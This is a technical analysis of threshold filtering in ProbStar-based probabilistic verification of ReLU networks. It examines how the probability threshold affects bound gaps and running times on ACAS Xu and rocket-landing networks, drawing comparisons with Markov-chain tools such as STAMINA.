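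If the verifier filters after every neuron, this ceiling limits the whole computation. Each neuron can at most double the list before the filter trims it again, so the list never exceeds about 197,000 sets, and processing all 300 neurons involves at most about 59 million sets in total. For a fixed threshold, the limit on the total grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas the number of activation patterns doubles with each added neuron.

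Filtering only at the end of each layer is less effective at limiting the number of sets, since a set can split many times before the next check. Fifty neurons correspond to 50 hyperplanes, which can divide one set in a space of five coefficients into as many as 2,369,936 pieces, though in practice most neurons do not cut most sets.

The ceiling on the work is consistent with the #P-hardness of computing violation probabilities because it comes with no guarantee about D. On hard problems, the verifier can stay under the ceiling and return a wide interval. Suppose a network divides its input set into a million pieces of equal probability, about 10⁻⁶ each. A filter with p_f = 10⁻⁵ discards all of them, so the verifier finishes quickly and returns an interval from 0 to the full input probability, which is sound but uninformative.

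### What the filter costs

Exact analysis calculates probabilities only for output sets that reach the forbidden region. A filtering verifier must also calculate them for intermediate sets, including many that turn out to be safe.

The verifier finds each probability by converting the coefficients to independent standard Gaussian variables z, then integrating a density proportional to exp(−½zᵀz) over the region where lb ≤ Cz ≤ ub. In Tran's notation, lb and ub are the lower and upper limits of the linear constraints. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that filtering intermediate sets may take a lot of computation.

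The filter therefore saves time only if the sets it removes would have caused more work than the extra integrals do. On network 1-7 under P3, it can remove little work because the exact analysis produces only 500 output sets. In the 2023 measurements that Goubault and Putot reproduce, the filtered run took 4.7 seconds and the exact run took 3.6 seconds, but in StarV's 2025 results the filtered run was slightly faster.

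The verifier could in principle avoid some of the integrals. A set that passes through a layer without splitting keeps its predicate, and therefore its probability. When a set splits, the probabilities of the two parts add up to the parent's, so the verifier could integrate over one part and find the other by subtraction. Any error in the parent's probability would then carry over to the part found by subtraction.

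A faster test could also discard some sets without integration. The verifier could enclose the polytope of coefficients in a box, using two linear programs per coefficient to find the limits. If the coefficients are independent, the box's probability is easy to compute. The box contains the polytope, so if the box's probability is below p_f, the set's is too, and the verifier can discard the set. Adding the box's probability to D would then slightly overstate the discarded mass. This widens the interval but keeps the upper bound valid, whereas understating D could put the upper bound below the true violation probability.

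## How does the threshold affect the gap and the running time?

With a threshold of one in a hundred thousand, StarV returned an upper bound of 0.054 for ACAS Xu network 1-6, almost 6,000 times the exact violation probability. The threshold limits the probability of each discarded set, but the width of the interval depends on their total probability.

### What determines the gap

The filtered bounds are L and L + D, so the gap is exactly the discarded mass D. If the filter discards m sets, each with a probability below p_f, then

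D < m · p_f.

A small p_f therefore gives a small gap only if m is not too large, and the algorithm puts no useful limit on m. With p_f = 10⁻⁵, about 100,000 sets just under the threshold could hold the entire input probability.

To see how D changes with the threshold, take an allowed input x and let q(x) be the probability of the output set that exact analysis would produce for x. A set is never more probable than its parent, so if q(x) is at least p_f, every earlier set that contains x also passes the filter, and x survives. If q(x) is below p_f, the filter discards x at the last layer or sooner. So the discarded region is

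R(p_f) = { x in X : q(x) < p_f },

and the gap is the probability of drawing an input from that region. (This assumes that the verifier also filters after the last layer that splits sets. If it stops filtering earlier, the same argument works with the sets at the last check.)

Lowering the threshold can only remove inputs from R(p_f), because any q(x) below the smaller threshold is also below the larger one. Once p_f is no greater than the smallest nonzero probability of any output set, R(p_f) has probability zero and the result is exact. A ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so such a threshold always exists. Using one is rarely sensible, though, because the verifier would then do all the work of exact analysis and also calculate the intermediate probabilities.

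The formula for R(p_f) does not include the forbidden region, so two properties with the same input box and network have the same gap, even if one fails half the time and the other never fails.

The filter keeps the most probable output sets, so no other choice of the same number of sets would leave a smaller gap. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on how unevenly the network divides the probability among the output sets.

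### One network in detail

In the 2025 results that Tran and colleagues published, network 1-6 under P2 has the following figures.

| | p_f = 0 | p_f = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Output sets | 376,352 | 4,874 |
| Output sets that reach the forbidden region | 80,621 | 2,662 |
| Lower bound | 0.00000907 | 0.00000388 |
| Upper bound | 0.00000907 | 0.0538 |
| Time in seconds | 1,287 | 228 |

The gap is 0.05383. Dividing it by p_f gives 5,382.9, so StarV must have discarded at least 5,383 sets. It probably discarded more, since that minimum would require every discarded set to have a probability almost equal to the threshold.

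The filter kept 1.3 per cent of the output sets, and these hold 94.5 per cent of the input probability. The other 371,478 sets have an average probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The average over all sets in the exact analysis is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, about a quarter of the threshold, so if the sets were equally probable, the filter would have discarded them all and returned a gap of 0.987.

Dividing the target gap by the number of output sets gives a threshold that is certain to be small enough. With 376,352 sets, a threshold of 0.001 / 376,352, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, keeps the gap below 0.001 however probability is distributed among them. A larger threshold might also work, but two measured settings are too few to identify it. A user cannot calculate the safe value in advance, because the number of output sets is only known after an exact analysis.

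The filtered run ended with 77 times fewer sets, but it was only 5.6 times as fast. This is partly because both runs start from the same single set and do much of the same work in the early layers, where most sets are still fairly probable. StarV also spends time processing sets that it later discards.

Computing fewer integrals probably also reduces the running time. Exact analysis needs 80,621 integrals, one for each output set that reaches the forbidden region. A filtered analysis that checks the last layer needs at least 12,919, made up of 5,383 for the discarded sets, 4,874 for the survivors and 2,662 for the unsafe parts of the survivors. This total leaves out the checks on sets that survive earlier layers. If every integral took the same time and nothing else took any, the speed-up could be at most 6.2. The observed speed-up of 5.6 is close to this, but the agreement may be partly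 coincidence, because the linear programs also take time and integrals with more inequalities are harder to compute.

The same count explains why filtering saves so little time on network 1-7 under P3. Exact analysis needs 500 integrals. The filter keeps 190 sets, all unsafe, and must discard at least 34 others to account for its gap of 0.000335, so it needs at least 414 integrals. The analysis took 6.6 seconds with the filter and 7.5 seconds without it.

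The filter works better on network 1-9 under P4. It keeps 142 of 471 output sets, and both bounds are 0.989244, so the combined probability of the 329 missing sets is too small to affect the sixth decimal place. Filtering still saves less than two seconds, because the exact analysis takes only 7.2 seconds.

### Fifteen cases from 2023

Goubault and Putot reproduce a larger set of results from the original ProbStar paper, with p_f = 10⁻⁵ in every filtered run. The gaps and speed-ups below are calculated from their figures. Times are in seconds, and the cases in each group are ordered from the shortest exact analysis to the longest.

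| Case | Filtered bounds | Gap | Reported exact value | Filtered time | Exact time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS Xu P2** | | | | | | |
| 5-3 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0326 | 0.033 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 140 | 419 | 3.0 |
| 3-1 | 0.0305 to 0.0726 | 0.042 | 0.0445 | 203 | 1,086 | 5.4 |
| 1-6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0528 | 0.053 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 207 | 1,424 | 6.9 |
| 4-1 | 0.0010 to 0.0716 | 0.071 | 0.0023 | 305 | 1,871 | 6.1 |
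| 2-2 | 0.0195 to 0.0940 | 0.075 | 0.0354 | 299 | 2,103 | 7.0 |
| 3-7 | 0.0023 to 0.0750 | 0.073 | 0.0040 | 331 | 2,598 | 7.8 |
| 4-7 | 0.0208 to 0.1081 | 0.087 | 0.0410 | 419 | 3,408 | 8.1 |
| 2-9 | 0.0003 to 0.1070 | 0.107 | 0.0010 | 505 | 4,561 | 9.0 |
| 3-6 | 0.0208 to 0.1069 | 0.086 | 0.0336 | 452 | 5,224 | 11.6 |
| **ACAS Xu P3 and P4** | | | | | | |
| 1-7 (P3) | 0.9801 to 0.9804 | 0.0003 | 0.9769 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
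| 1-9 (P4) | 0.9796 to 0.9800 | 0.0004 | 0.9892 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| **Rocket landing** | | | | | | |
| Property 2, network 1 | 0 to 0.0162 | 0.016 | 0 | 449 | 1,496 | 3.3 |
| Property 1, network 1 | 0 to 0.0536 | 0.054 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,230 | 5,164 | 4.2 |
| Property 1, network 0 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0675 | 0.067 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,159 | 5,904 | 5.1 |
| Property 2, network 0 | 0 to 0.1053 | 0.105 | 0 | 2,216 | 13,133 | 5.9 |

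The absolute times are rough. Goubault and Putot note that the original runs used between one and eight processor cores. When they repeated some of them on a slightly weaker computer, one core took about 7 to 10 times as long as the published figure, and four or eight cores took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. The speed-ups are more reliable, provided that both runs of a case used the same number of cores. (For the two cases under P3 and P4, the reported exact value lies outside the filtered interval, which numerical error must explain.)

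In the nine P2 cases and the four rocket cases, the gap and the speed-up both grow with the exact running time, with only a few neighbouring cases out of order. Filtering therefore saves the most time where it gives the widest intervals. One possible explanation is that the hard cases have many small pieces, which the verifier skips but whose probability it must add to the upper bound.

The violation probability has no such relationship with the gap, as the formula for R(p_f) predicts. Networks 1-6 and 3-1 have gaps of 0.053 and 0.042, although their reported violation probabilities differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

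The filtered running time is also roughly proportional to the gap in the nine P2 cases, where time divided by gap is between 3,900 and 5,300 seconds. A plausible reason is that both depend on how many sets come close to the threshold. Each such set takes time to process, and the filter is likely to discard part of its probability soon afterwards. For the rocket networks, the ratio is between about 17,000 and 28,000 seconds. These networks have nine inputs instead of five, which makes each integral and linear program larger, but the number of cores may also have differed.

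Tran and colleagues report a speed-up of up to ten times, but the speed-up for network 3-6 is slightly higher. In their 2025 experiments, they calculated bounds for 90 ACAS Xu queries in about 24 hours, and single queries took between five seconds and two hours.

### Why some networks lose more than others

At a threshold of p_f = 10⁻⁵, a set that starts with the input probability of P2 and loses half its probability at every split stays above the threshold for 16 splits and falls below it at the seventeenth. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons, so a set can only stay above the threshold to the end if most neurons either do not split it or remove a small part of its probability. If each of the 300 neurons removed 1 per cent of the remaining probability, 4.9 per cent of the original would be left.

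An artificial network shows how the number of inputs, the number of unstable neurons and the variance of the inputs affect the result. Suppose the inputs are independent, and each ranges from −3 to 3 and follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each input has five hidden neurons, which switch between active and inactive at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 respectively. These switching points divide the input box into a regular grid of cells. Each cell's probability is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, so the gap can be calculated exactly.

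| Inputs | Cuts per input | Standard deviation | Cells | Gap at p_f = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 7,776 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 7,776 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | 248,832 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 10,077,696 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the filter discards 4,032 cells, just over half the total, and loses only 1.2 per cent of the probability. The discarded cells are near the corners and edges of the box, where several inputs are far from their means.

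Halving the standard deviation concentrates the probability near the centre of the box. The 32 cells that touch the centre then hold 79 per cent of the probability, up from 15 per cent, and the gap falls by a factor of ten. But an analyst can't choose a small variance just to get narrow bounds, because the input distribution is part of the verification problem and changing it also changes the violation probability.

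Having more unstable neurons has the opposite effect. With cuts at every half unit, the network has 55 unstable neurons instead of 25. The cells become so small that even some fairly close to the centre fall below the threshold, and the gap rises to 0.21.

Adding inputs causes the largest losses here, because a cell's probability is a product with one factor per input. Even the most probable cells of the nine-input grid have a probability of only 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Moving two of the inputs one cell outward lowers the probability to just under the 10⁻⁵ threshold, so the filter discards nearly every cell outside the very centre.

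Real networks do not cut their input space into a regular grid, and their gaps can be much smaller than a grid's. Network 1-6 has more output sets than the third grid but only a quarter of its gap, so its pieces must be far more unequal in probability. The rocket networks have nine inputs, but their gaps are at most 0.105, far below 0.83. They have only 100 hidden neurons, and a neuron that never switches within the box adds no cut. Having many inputs is a warning sign of a large gap, but the gap also depends on where the cuts fall.

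### Choosing a threshold: the example of STAMINA

StarV leaves the choice of p_f to the user, who generally cannot know how the probability is distributed among the pieces. Researchers who verify Markov chains faced the same problem earlier. A continuous-time Markov chain is a system that jumps from state to state at random times, with a given rate for each possible jump. It may have infinitely many states, for example when a state records how many molecules of a protein a cell contains.

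*STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that explores such a system outward from its initial state. The tool estimates the probability of reaching each state and stops exploring wherever the estimate falls below a threshold. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.25 and the initial state has two successors, with estimates of 0.8 and 0.2. The tool continues from the first but not from the second, unless it later finds another route that raises the second state's estimate.

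All transitions into the unexplored part lead to a single artificial state that the system cannot leave. The lower bound is the probability that the property holds within the explored part, and the upper bound adds the probability of ending in the artificial state. This added probability corresponds to the discarded mass D.

The user of STAMINA also sets a tolerance for the gap. If the first interval is too wide, the tool divides the threshold by 1,000, explores further and calculates new bounds. It stops when the gap is below the tolerance, when the interval no longer contains the limit the user wants to check, or after a maximum number of rounds, which was ten in the experiments.

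One of the test cases is a genetic toggle switch, a circuit of genes that a chemical turns on. Neupane and colleagues calculated the probability that it turns on within 2,100 seconds, roughly one cell cycle, with and without the chemical. At a threshold of 10⁻³, the intervals ran from 0 to 0.9997 and from 0 to 0.6975, so they gave almost no information. At 10⁻⁹, the probability of switching on by mistake, without the chemical, lay between 0.0131 and 0.0136. All their experiments reached the tolerance of 0.001 before the tenth round.

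Unlike STAMINA, INFAMY explores every path to the same depth regardless of its probability. In a model of a server that attends 20 stations in turn, INFAMY built about 31 million states, while STAMINA built 113,000. On small models, STAMINA's extra bookkeeping could outweigh the benefit of filtering. With 12 stations, STAMINA took 24 seconds and INFAMY took three. Filtering also gains nothing on network 1-7.

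Even a reasonable starting threshold can be too high by many orders of magnitude. In *STAMINA 2.0*, Roberts, Neupane and colleagues tested the original version of the tool on a more complicated genetic circuit. Starting thresholds of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻²⁰ both left the interval too wide. When they lowered the threshold to 10⁻³⁵, the tool still ran out of memory or rounds for some input changes. In one of these cases, its interval was still 0.006 to 0.92, whereas the new version found an interval of 0.0166 to 0.0168.

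The new version starts with a threshold of 1 and divides it by 1.25 each time. Reaching 10⁻⁵ takes 52 reductions, which is too many to run a full analysis after each one. Instead, the tool predicts the gap by adding up the estimated probabilities of the states where it stopped exploring. It calculates the actual bounds once the prediction is below half the tolerance. If the gap is still too wide, it lowers the limit on the predicted gap and continues. On the circuit, where both versions succeeded, the new version needed about 90 per cent less time and 90 per cent fewer states than the old one. Roberts and colleagues chose the default settings by experiment and say there seems to be no strong theoretical basis for preferring particular values.

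STAMINA takes longer when the user asks for a narrower interval, according to the survey *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024).

### Applying the same idea to a neural network

The gap is easier to calculate for a ReLU network than for a Markov chain. A chain can return to an earlier state, so probability can flow back into the explored region, and STAMINA has to estimate where it ends up. In a ProbStar analysis, each set comes from exactly one parent, and its probability passes only to its own descendants. Once the verifier has discarded a set, that set's contribution to the gap is therefore known, apart from numerical error.

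To guarantee that their method finishes exploring, Roberts and colleagues also require a positive threshold below which the states have a small enough total probability. Such a threshold may not exist if there are infinitely many states, but it always exists if there are finitely many linear pieces, although it may then be too low for the available time and memory.

A verifier could therefore take a tolerance for the gap as input and lower the threshold p_f until D is within that tolerance. D never decreases during a run, so the verifier can stop the run as soon as D exceeds the tolerance and try a smaller threshold. If each run takes at least twice as long as the one before, the earlier runs together take less time than the last.

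The verifier could avoid most of the repetition by storing the discarded sets, though this requires memory. When the threshold falls, it retrieves the sets whose probability now passes and continues from the layer where it discarded them. It doesn't need to reprocess the sets that survived before, because lowering the threshold can only shrink the discarded region.

The tolerance should be based on the requirement. For network 1-6, p_f = 10⁻⁵ is small enough if the limit is one in ten, but a limit of one in a thousand requires D to fall below 0.001. If memory is the main constraint, the user can instead choose p_f based on the largest number of sets the computer can hold, and see what gap results. At most (input probability) / p_f sets remain after each check.

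### Programs with too many paths

A second precedent comes from the analysis of probabilistic programs, which make random choices or work with uncertain data. A path is a sequence of branches through such a program, and a program with loops may have infinitely many paths. In *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013) wanted guaranteed bounds on the probability that an assertion about a program's variables holds. Their examples include medical decision making and systems in which software controls physical equipment.

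Sankaranarayanan and colleagues analyse a finite set of paths that together cover enough of the program's behaviour. For each path, they use symbolic execution to find the conditions under which the program follows it, much as a ProbStar's predicate records the splits that produced it. They then use a volume calculation to bound the probability of those conditions. Finally, they add up the intervals for all the paths and combine the result with a "coverage" bound, which accounts for the paths they have not analysed.

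The gap in this method has two sources, the probability of the missing paths and the width of the intervals for the analysed paths. ProbStar filtering reports only the first, because it treats each calculated set probability as exact. *Model Checking CSL for Markov Population Models* (2011) also uses a bound where an exact figure is unavailable. To calculate long-run probabilities, it keeps a finite window of states and increases the upper bound by a limit on the probability outside that window.

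Choosing paths by coverage suggests a way to predict the gap of a neural network before the main analysis. The gap is the probability that a random input falls in an output set less probable than p_f. The verifier can estimate it by drawing inputs at random, running the network on each, and recording which neurons are active. That pattern determines the polytope around the input, and one integral gives the polytope's probability, q(x). The estimated gap for a given threshold is the share of all draws that land in the allowed box and have q(x) below that threshold. The same sample can be used for every threshold.

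With 1,000 draws, an estimate of a true gap of 0.054 would typically be off by no more than about 0.007. For network 1-6, this would take at most 1,000 integrals, far fewer than the filtered analysis needs. An unlucky sample could lead the user to pick a poor threshold, but it could not make the final bounds wrong, because the filtered analysis still adds up the discarded mass itself.

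## What can be concluded from the filtered bounds?

A filtered analysis returns a lower bound L and an upper bound L + D on the violation probability p, but its user usually wants to know whether the network meets a requirement. The simplest requirement is that p be at most some limit θ. We assume for now that the verifier computes every probability correctly, so p lies between the two bounds.

### Testing a requirement

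The verifier has proved that the network meets the requirement if L + D is at most θ, and that it doesn't if L is greater than θ. Otherwise the result is undecided. This doesn't mean that p is close to θ, because p could be anywhere between L and L + D.

Rearranging L + D ≤ θ shows how little probability the filter may discard if it is to leave a proof possible:

D ≤ θ − L.

In a proof, the probability of the violations the verifier has found (L) plus the discarded probability mass (D) must not exceed the limit θ. D therefore cannot exceed θ, even if the network is perfectly safe.

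The bounds always show whether p is above or below θ if D is smaller than the distance between p and θ. When p is below θ by more than D, the upper bound L + D is at most p + D, which is less than θ. When p is above θ by more than D, the lower bound is at least p − D, which is greater than θ. Filtering may therefore need a much smaller threshold when θ is close to p than when it is far from p.

ACAS Xu network 1-6 meets a limit of one in ten thousand on the probability of violating P2. The exact probability that Tran and colleagues report is 0.0000091, about one-eleventh of the limit. The filtered analysis found violations with a probability of 0.0000039, so it could prove that the network meets the limit only if the discarded mass were at most 0.0000961. The discarded mass was 0.0538, about 560 times too large. Because the limit lies between the lower and upper bounds, the filtered analysis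 can't determine whether the network meets it. For a million allowed inputs drawn from the assumed distribution, the expected number of violations is between 4 and about 55,000 according to the filtered bounds, and about 9 according to the exact analysis.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) states the same question in terms of safety, asking whether the probability of a safe output is at least η, where η = 1 − θ. Filtering with a fixed positive threshold is sound but incomplete for this question, because it fails to prove a true statement about network 1-6. The BaB-prob algorithm keeps refining its bounds until they answer the question.

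The nine networks tested under P2 in the 2023 experiments show how often a threshold of 10⁻⁵ is good enough. The table applies three limits to the bounds that Goubault and Putot reproduce.

| Limit θ | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-6, 2-2, 3-1, 3-7, 4-1, 5-3 | none | 2-9, 3-6, 4-7 |
| 0.01 | none | 2-2, 3-1, 3-6, 4-7 | 1-6, 2-9, 3-7, 4-1, 5-3 |
| 0.001 | none | 2-2, 3-1, 3-6, 3-7, 4-1, 4-7 | 1-6, 2-9, 5-3 |

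In every undecided case, the reported exact value meets the limit. At the two stricter limits, the verifier with filtering refuted every network that fails but could not prove that any passing network passes. It can refute a requirement once it finds enough violations, and for the four networks refuted at 0.01 it found between 51 and 68 per cent of the violation probability. But to prove a requirement, it has to account for nearly all the allowed inputs, including those in the many small sets that the filter drops.

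The same bounds cannot rank the networks, even though the reported exact values differ by a factor of more than 20 million. The largest of the nine lower bounds is 0.0305 and the smallest upper bound is 0.0326, so all nine intervals overlap.

Some requirements involve several probabilities. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a hiring network subject to a fairness rule: the hiring rate for a disadvantaged group must be at least 0.8 times the rate for an advantaged group. A verifier can test such a rule by combining the least favourable bounds. If the first rate lies between 0.42 and 0.45 and the second between 0.46 and 0.50, the ratio is at least 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84, so the network passes. Wide intervals are a bigger problem here than with a single probability, because the uncertainty in both rates affects the ratio.

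### What happens to yes-or-no verdicts

A positive lower bound proves that the network is unsafe in the qualitative sense that some input leads to the forbidden region. The filter does not enlarge the sets it keeps, so any part of a surviving set that lies in the forbidden region comes from real inputs. To find such an input, the verifier picks coefficients α that satisfy both the set's predicate and the inequalities of the forbidden region, then substitutes them into the formula for the input set. Anyone can check the result by running the network on that input.

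The verifier can find violations less probable than the threshold p_f, because the filter compares p_f with the probability of the whole set. For network 5-3 under P2, the filtered analysis found violations with a total probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is thousands of times below the threshold but most of the reported exact value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. These violations evidently lay in sets that were mostly safe and probable enough to pass the filter.

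A lower bound of zero, on the other hand, does not prove safety. Two of the rocket-landing results in Goubault and Putot's comparison illustrate the problem:

- For property 2 on network 0, the filtered bounds are 0 and 0.105, and the exact value is 0.
- For property 1 on network 1, the filtered bounds are 0 and 0.054, and the exact value is 8.7 × 10⁻⁸.

In both cases the surviving sets contain no violation that contributes to the lower bound, so that bound is zero. Only the second network violates its property, but the filter discarded every set in which it does so. The filtered bounds don't distinguish the two cases, so the correct verdict for both is "unknown". A tool that reported "safe" whenever the lower bound was zero would be wrong about the second network.

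To prove safety, the verifier must also examine the discarded sets. It could store them and pass them to a qualitative method, which only has to show that none of them reaches the forbidden region, without calculating more probabilities.

Even an exact probability of zero does not strictly prove safety. An output set might touch the forbidden region only along an edge, and the inputs that reach it could then have probability zero even though they exist. Exact analysis proves safety when linear programs show that no output set meets the forbidden region.

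### An incomplete list of counterexamples

Filtering also removes some of the polytopes of unsafe inputs that exact analysis would list. For network 1-6, it cuts the list from 80,621 polytopes to 2,662. The remaining 3 per cent account for 43 per cent of the violation probability.

Every region on the shorter list is genuine, so a developer can still use it to study how the network fails or to collect examples for retraining. The list is less suitable for checking a repair. A retrained network that behaves correctly in all 2,662 regions may still fail in the others, so the developer would have to verify the new network from the start.

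The omissions also matter for a monitor that checks inputs during operation and switches to a backup system when one looks dangerous. If the monitor blocks only the listed regions, it lets through all the violations that the filter discarded. A safer design accepts an input only if it lies in a region that the verifier has proved safe. The probability that such a monitor rejects an allowed input is the upper bound, L + D, divided by the input probability. For network 1-6 it would reject about 5.5 per cent of allowed inputs, while a monitor based on the exact analysis would reject about one in 100,000.

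### Inputs outside the box

StarV counts every input outside the box as a violation when it computes the maximum for the whole Gaussian, which adds 1 − 0.986574 = 0.013426 to the upper bound for P2. This amount is added even when the threshold is zero. For network 1-6, exact analysis gives a violation probability of 0.0000091 within the box but a maximum of 0.0134 for the whole Gaussian. If the limit of one in ten thousand applied to the whole Gaussian, even exact analysis could not determine whether the network meets it.

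Whether the outside inputs should count depends on what the box represents. In the ACAS Xu properties, it describes a situation, such as an intruder that is far away and much slower, and the property does not apply to inputs outside it. The relevant quantity is then the probability of a violation given that the input is in the box. Dividing by the input probability raises the upper bound for network 1-6 from 0.0538 to 0.0546. A user can instead leave the bounds unchanged and multiply the limit θ by the input probability.

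For network 1-7 under P3, StarV's figure of 0.986574 equals the input probability, so the conditional probability is 1. Every allowed input therefore violates the property, except possibly those whose outputs lie on the border of the forbidden region. The network's output changes continuously, so if one allowed input had an output clearly outside that region, all sufficiently close inputs would too. Those inputs would fill a small volume of the box, which has positive probability under a Gaussian, and the conditional probability would be below 1. The published figures have only six digits, so on their own they can't rule out a very small safe region. But Goubault and Putot's method, which encloses sets of outputs instead of integrating over polytopes, returned 1 for both bounds. All ten million random inputs in StarV's sampling test also violated the property.

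A filtered analysis could not establish this result. If the filter discards any probability, the conditional lower bound stays below 1, and the discarded sets might be safe.

In other applications, the box is just a convenient cutoff for a Gaussian that models, say, sensor noise. Inputs can then fall outside the box, so the maximum for the whole Gaussian is the appropriate upper bound. The user can make such inputs less likely by choosing a larger box. Wang and Tsiotras replace an unbounded input space with a set that contains the input with probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses a small δ. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* suggests a box with a probability above 99.999 per cent. With five independent inputs, this requires limits about 4.8 standard deviations from the mean. However, a larger box may contain more linear pieces.

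The probability outside the box also grows with the number of inputs. If every input has limits at three standard deviations, this probability is 2.4 per cent for nine independent inputs and 88 per cent for the 784 pixels of a small image.

Published gaps are comparable only if inputs outside the box are treated the same way. For network 3-1 under P2, the original ProbStar results have a gap of 0.042, but the hull-generation paper lists 0.056 for ProbStar with the same threshold. The difference of 0.0134 is the probability outside the box, which the hull-generation paper's lower bound on safety does not count as safe.

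### A different input distribution

The bounds hold for the distribution the user specified. The division of the network into linear pieces doesn't depend on this distribution, but the probability of each piece and the filter's choice of which pieces to drop do.

The earlier example network has one input, x, from −3 to 3, and fails when x is at least 1.5. With a Gaussian input and p_f = 0.05, the bounds on the violation probability for inputs in this range are 0.0442 and 0.0871. If all values from −3 to 3 are equally likely, the violation probability is 0.25, far above the upper bound. The two discarded intervals, from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3, now hold a third of the probability instead of 4 per cent. A verifier that had stored all its regions could recalculate the bounds for the uniform distribution as 0.083 and 0.417. It could not do this from the old values of L and D alone, because they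 don't include information about where the probability lies.

The upper bound can be converted to a limited extent if the two distributions are similar. If the new probability density is at most k times the old one everywhere, no event can become more than k times as probable, so k times the old upper bound is a valid new one. With k = 2, the conditional upper bound for network 1-6 would rise from 0.055 to 0.109. But switching from StarV's Gaussian to a uniform distribution multiplies the density at the corners of the five-input box by about 74 million, so the converted bound is far above 1.

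Dependence between inputs can greatly change the probability of failure even if each input's distribution stays the same. Suppose a network fails when two Gaussian inputs are both more than two standard deviations above their means. This happens with probability 0.0005 if the inputs are independent and 0.023 if they always rise and fall together, a 44-fold difference. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) treats both the input distributions and the dependence between inputs as uncertain.

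Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, point out that distributional assumptions limit purely statistical verification. ProbStar analysis does not justify its bounds with random samples, but it has the same limitation. A proof that p is at most one in ten thousand applies to the real system only to the extent that the assumed distribution describes the inputs the system will receive, including rare ones.

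The probability calculation assumes random inputs, so it does not apply when an adversary chooses the input. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) note in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* that much work on robustness concerns the worst input within a bounded set, whereas their own method assumes a random input with known means and covariances. Random inputs to network 1-6 rarely violate P2, but the tool nnenum found a violation in only 1.6 seconds. An adversary could do the same, and could also search the improbable regions that the filter discards. Ensuring safety for every allowed input requires a proof, however small the upper bound on the violation probability.

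## Do the bounds survive numerical integration?

The proof that the violation probability lies between L and L + D treats both numbers as exact, but StarV has to calculate them numerically, one polytope at a time.

### From a box to a polytope

When the coordinates of a Gaussian are independent, the probability of a box is a product of factors of this form, one per coordinate:

P(a ≤ x ≤ b) = ½ [ erf((b − μ) / (σ√2)) − erf((a − μ) / (σ√2)) ].

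Here erf is the error function. The product works only when the limits on each coordinate do not depend on the others, and a slanted face makes them dependent. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) has probability 0.4661, so by symmetry the half where α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 has probability 0.2330. A cut such as α₁ + 2α₂ ≤ 0.3 has no such symmetry, so the verifier has to integrate numerically.

Substituting y = Cα turns the polytope Cα ≤ d into the box y ≤ d, but the difficulty remains because the coordinates of y are correlated. Boetius and colleagues point out that even a box has no closed-form probability under a general multivariate Gaussian. The correlation is extreme for ACAS Xu under P2, where y can have 314 coordinates that all depend on the same five coefficients.

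### Two ways to estimate the integral

The original ProbStar paper, *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks using ProbStars* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023), cites two families of estimators, one by Alan Genz and his co-authors and one by Zdravko Botev.

Genz's method first rotates the coefficients so that the first inequality involves only one of them, the second at most two, and so on. Then, for each coefficient in order, it finds the interval that the inequalities allow, records the interval's probability, and draws a value from the interval. The product of the recorded probabilities is one estimate of the integral, and the method averages many such products.

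In the half-square, α₁ ranges from −1 to 1, which has probability 0.6827. If α₁ is drawn as 0.4, α₂ must lie between −1 and −0.4, which has probability 0.1859, so the estimate is 0.6827 × 0.1859 = 0.127. Drawing −0.1 instead gives 0.260. The average of the two is 0.194, and further draws bring it closer to 0.2330. Genz uses evenly spread points with a random shift instead of independent random ones, and repeats the calculation with several shifts. The spread of the results gives an estimate of the error.

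This procedure can work poorly on a ProbStar because a ProbStar has far more inequalities than coefficients. With five coefficients and 314 inequalities, about 310 inequalities apply only at the last coefficient. If no value of that coefficient satisfies them all, the draw contributes zero. On a thin polytope, most draws may contribute zero, and the estimate then depends on the few that do not.

Botev's minimax tilting method addresses this problem. It shifts the centre of each draw's distribution towards values that leave room for the later inequalities, and weights each draw to correct for the shift. The average weight is the estimate. Botev chooses the shifts that minimise the largest possible weight. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so this weight is also an upper bound on the probability, apart from rounding error, though possibly a loose one.

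It is not entirely clear whether StarV uses a routine of Genz's type or minimax tilting. Tran's 2025 slides describe the distribution as a multivariate "law under linear restrictions", which echoes the title of Botev's 2017 paper, *The normal law under linear restrictions*. That suggests minimax tilting, but neither the slides nor the StarV paper names a routine. The list of software dependencies in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / V2A2 / StarV* includes SciPy, a scientific library that offers a routine of Genz's type, but no separate package for tilting. StarV may still contain its own tilting code and use SciPy for something else.

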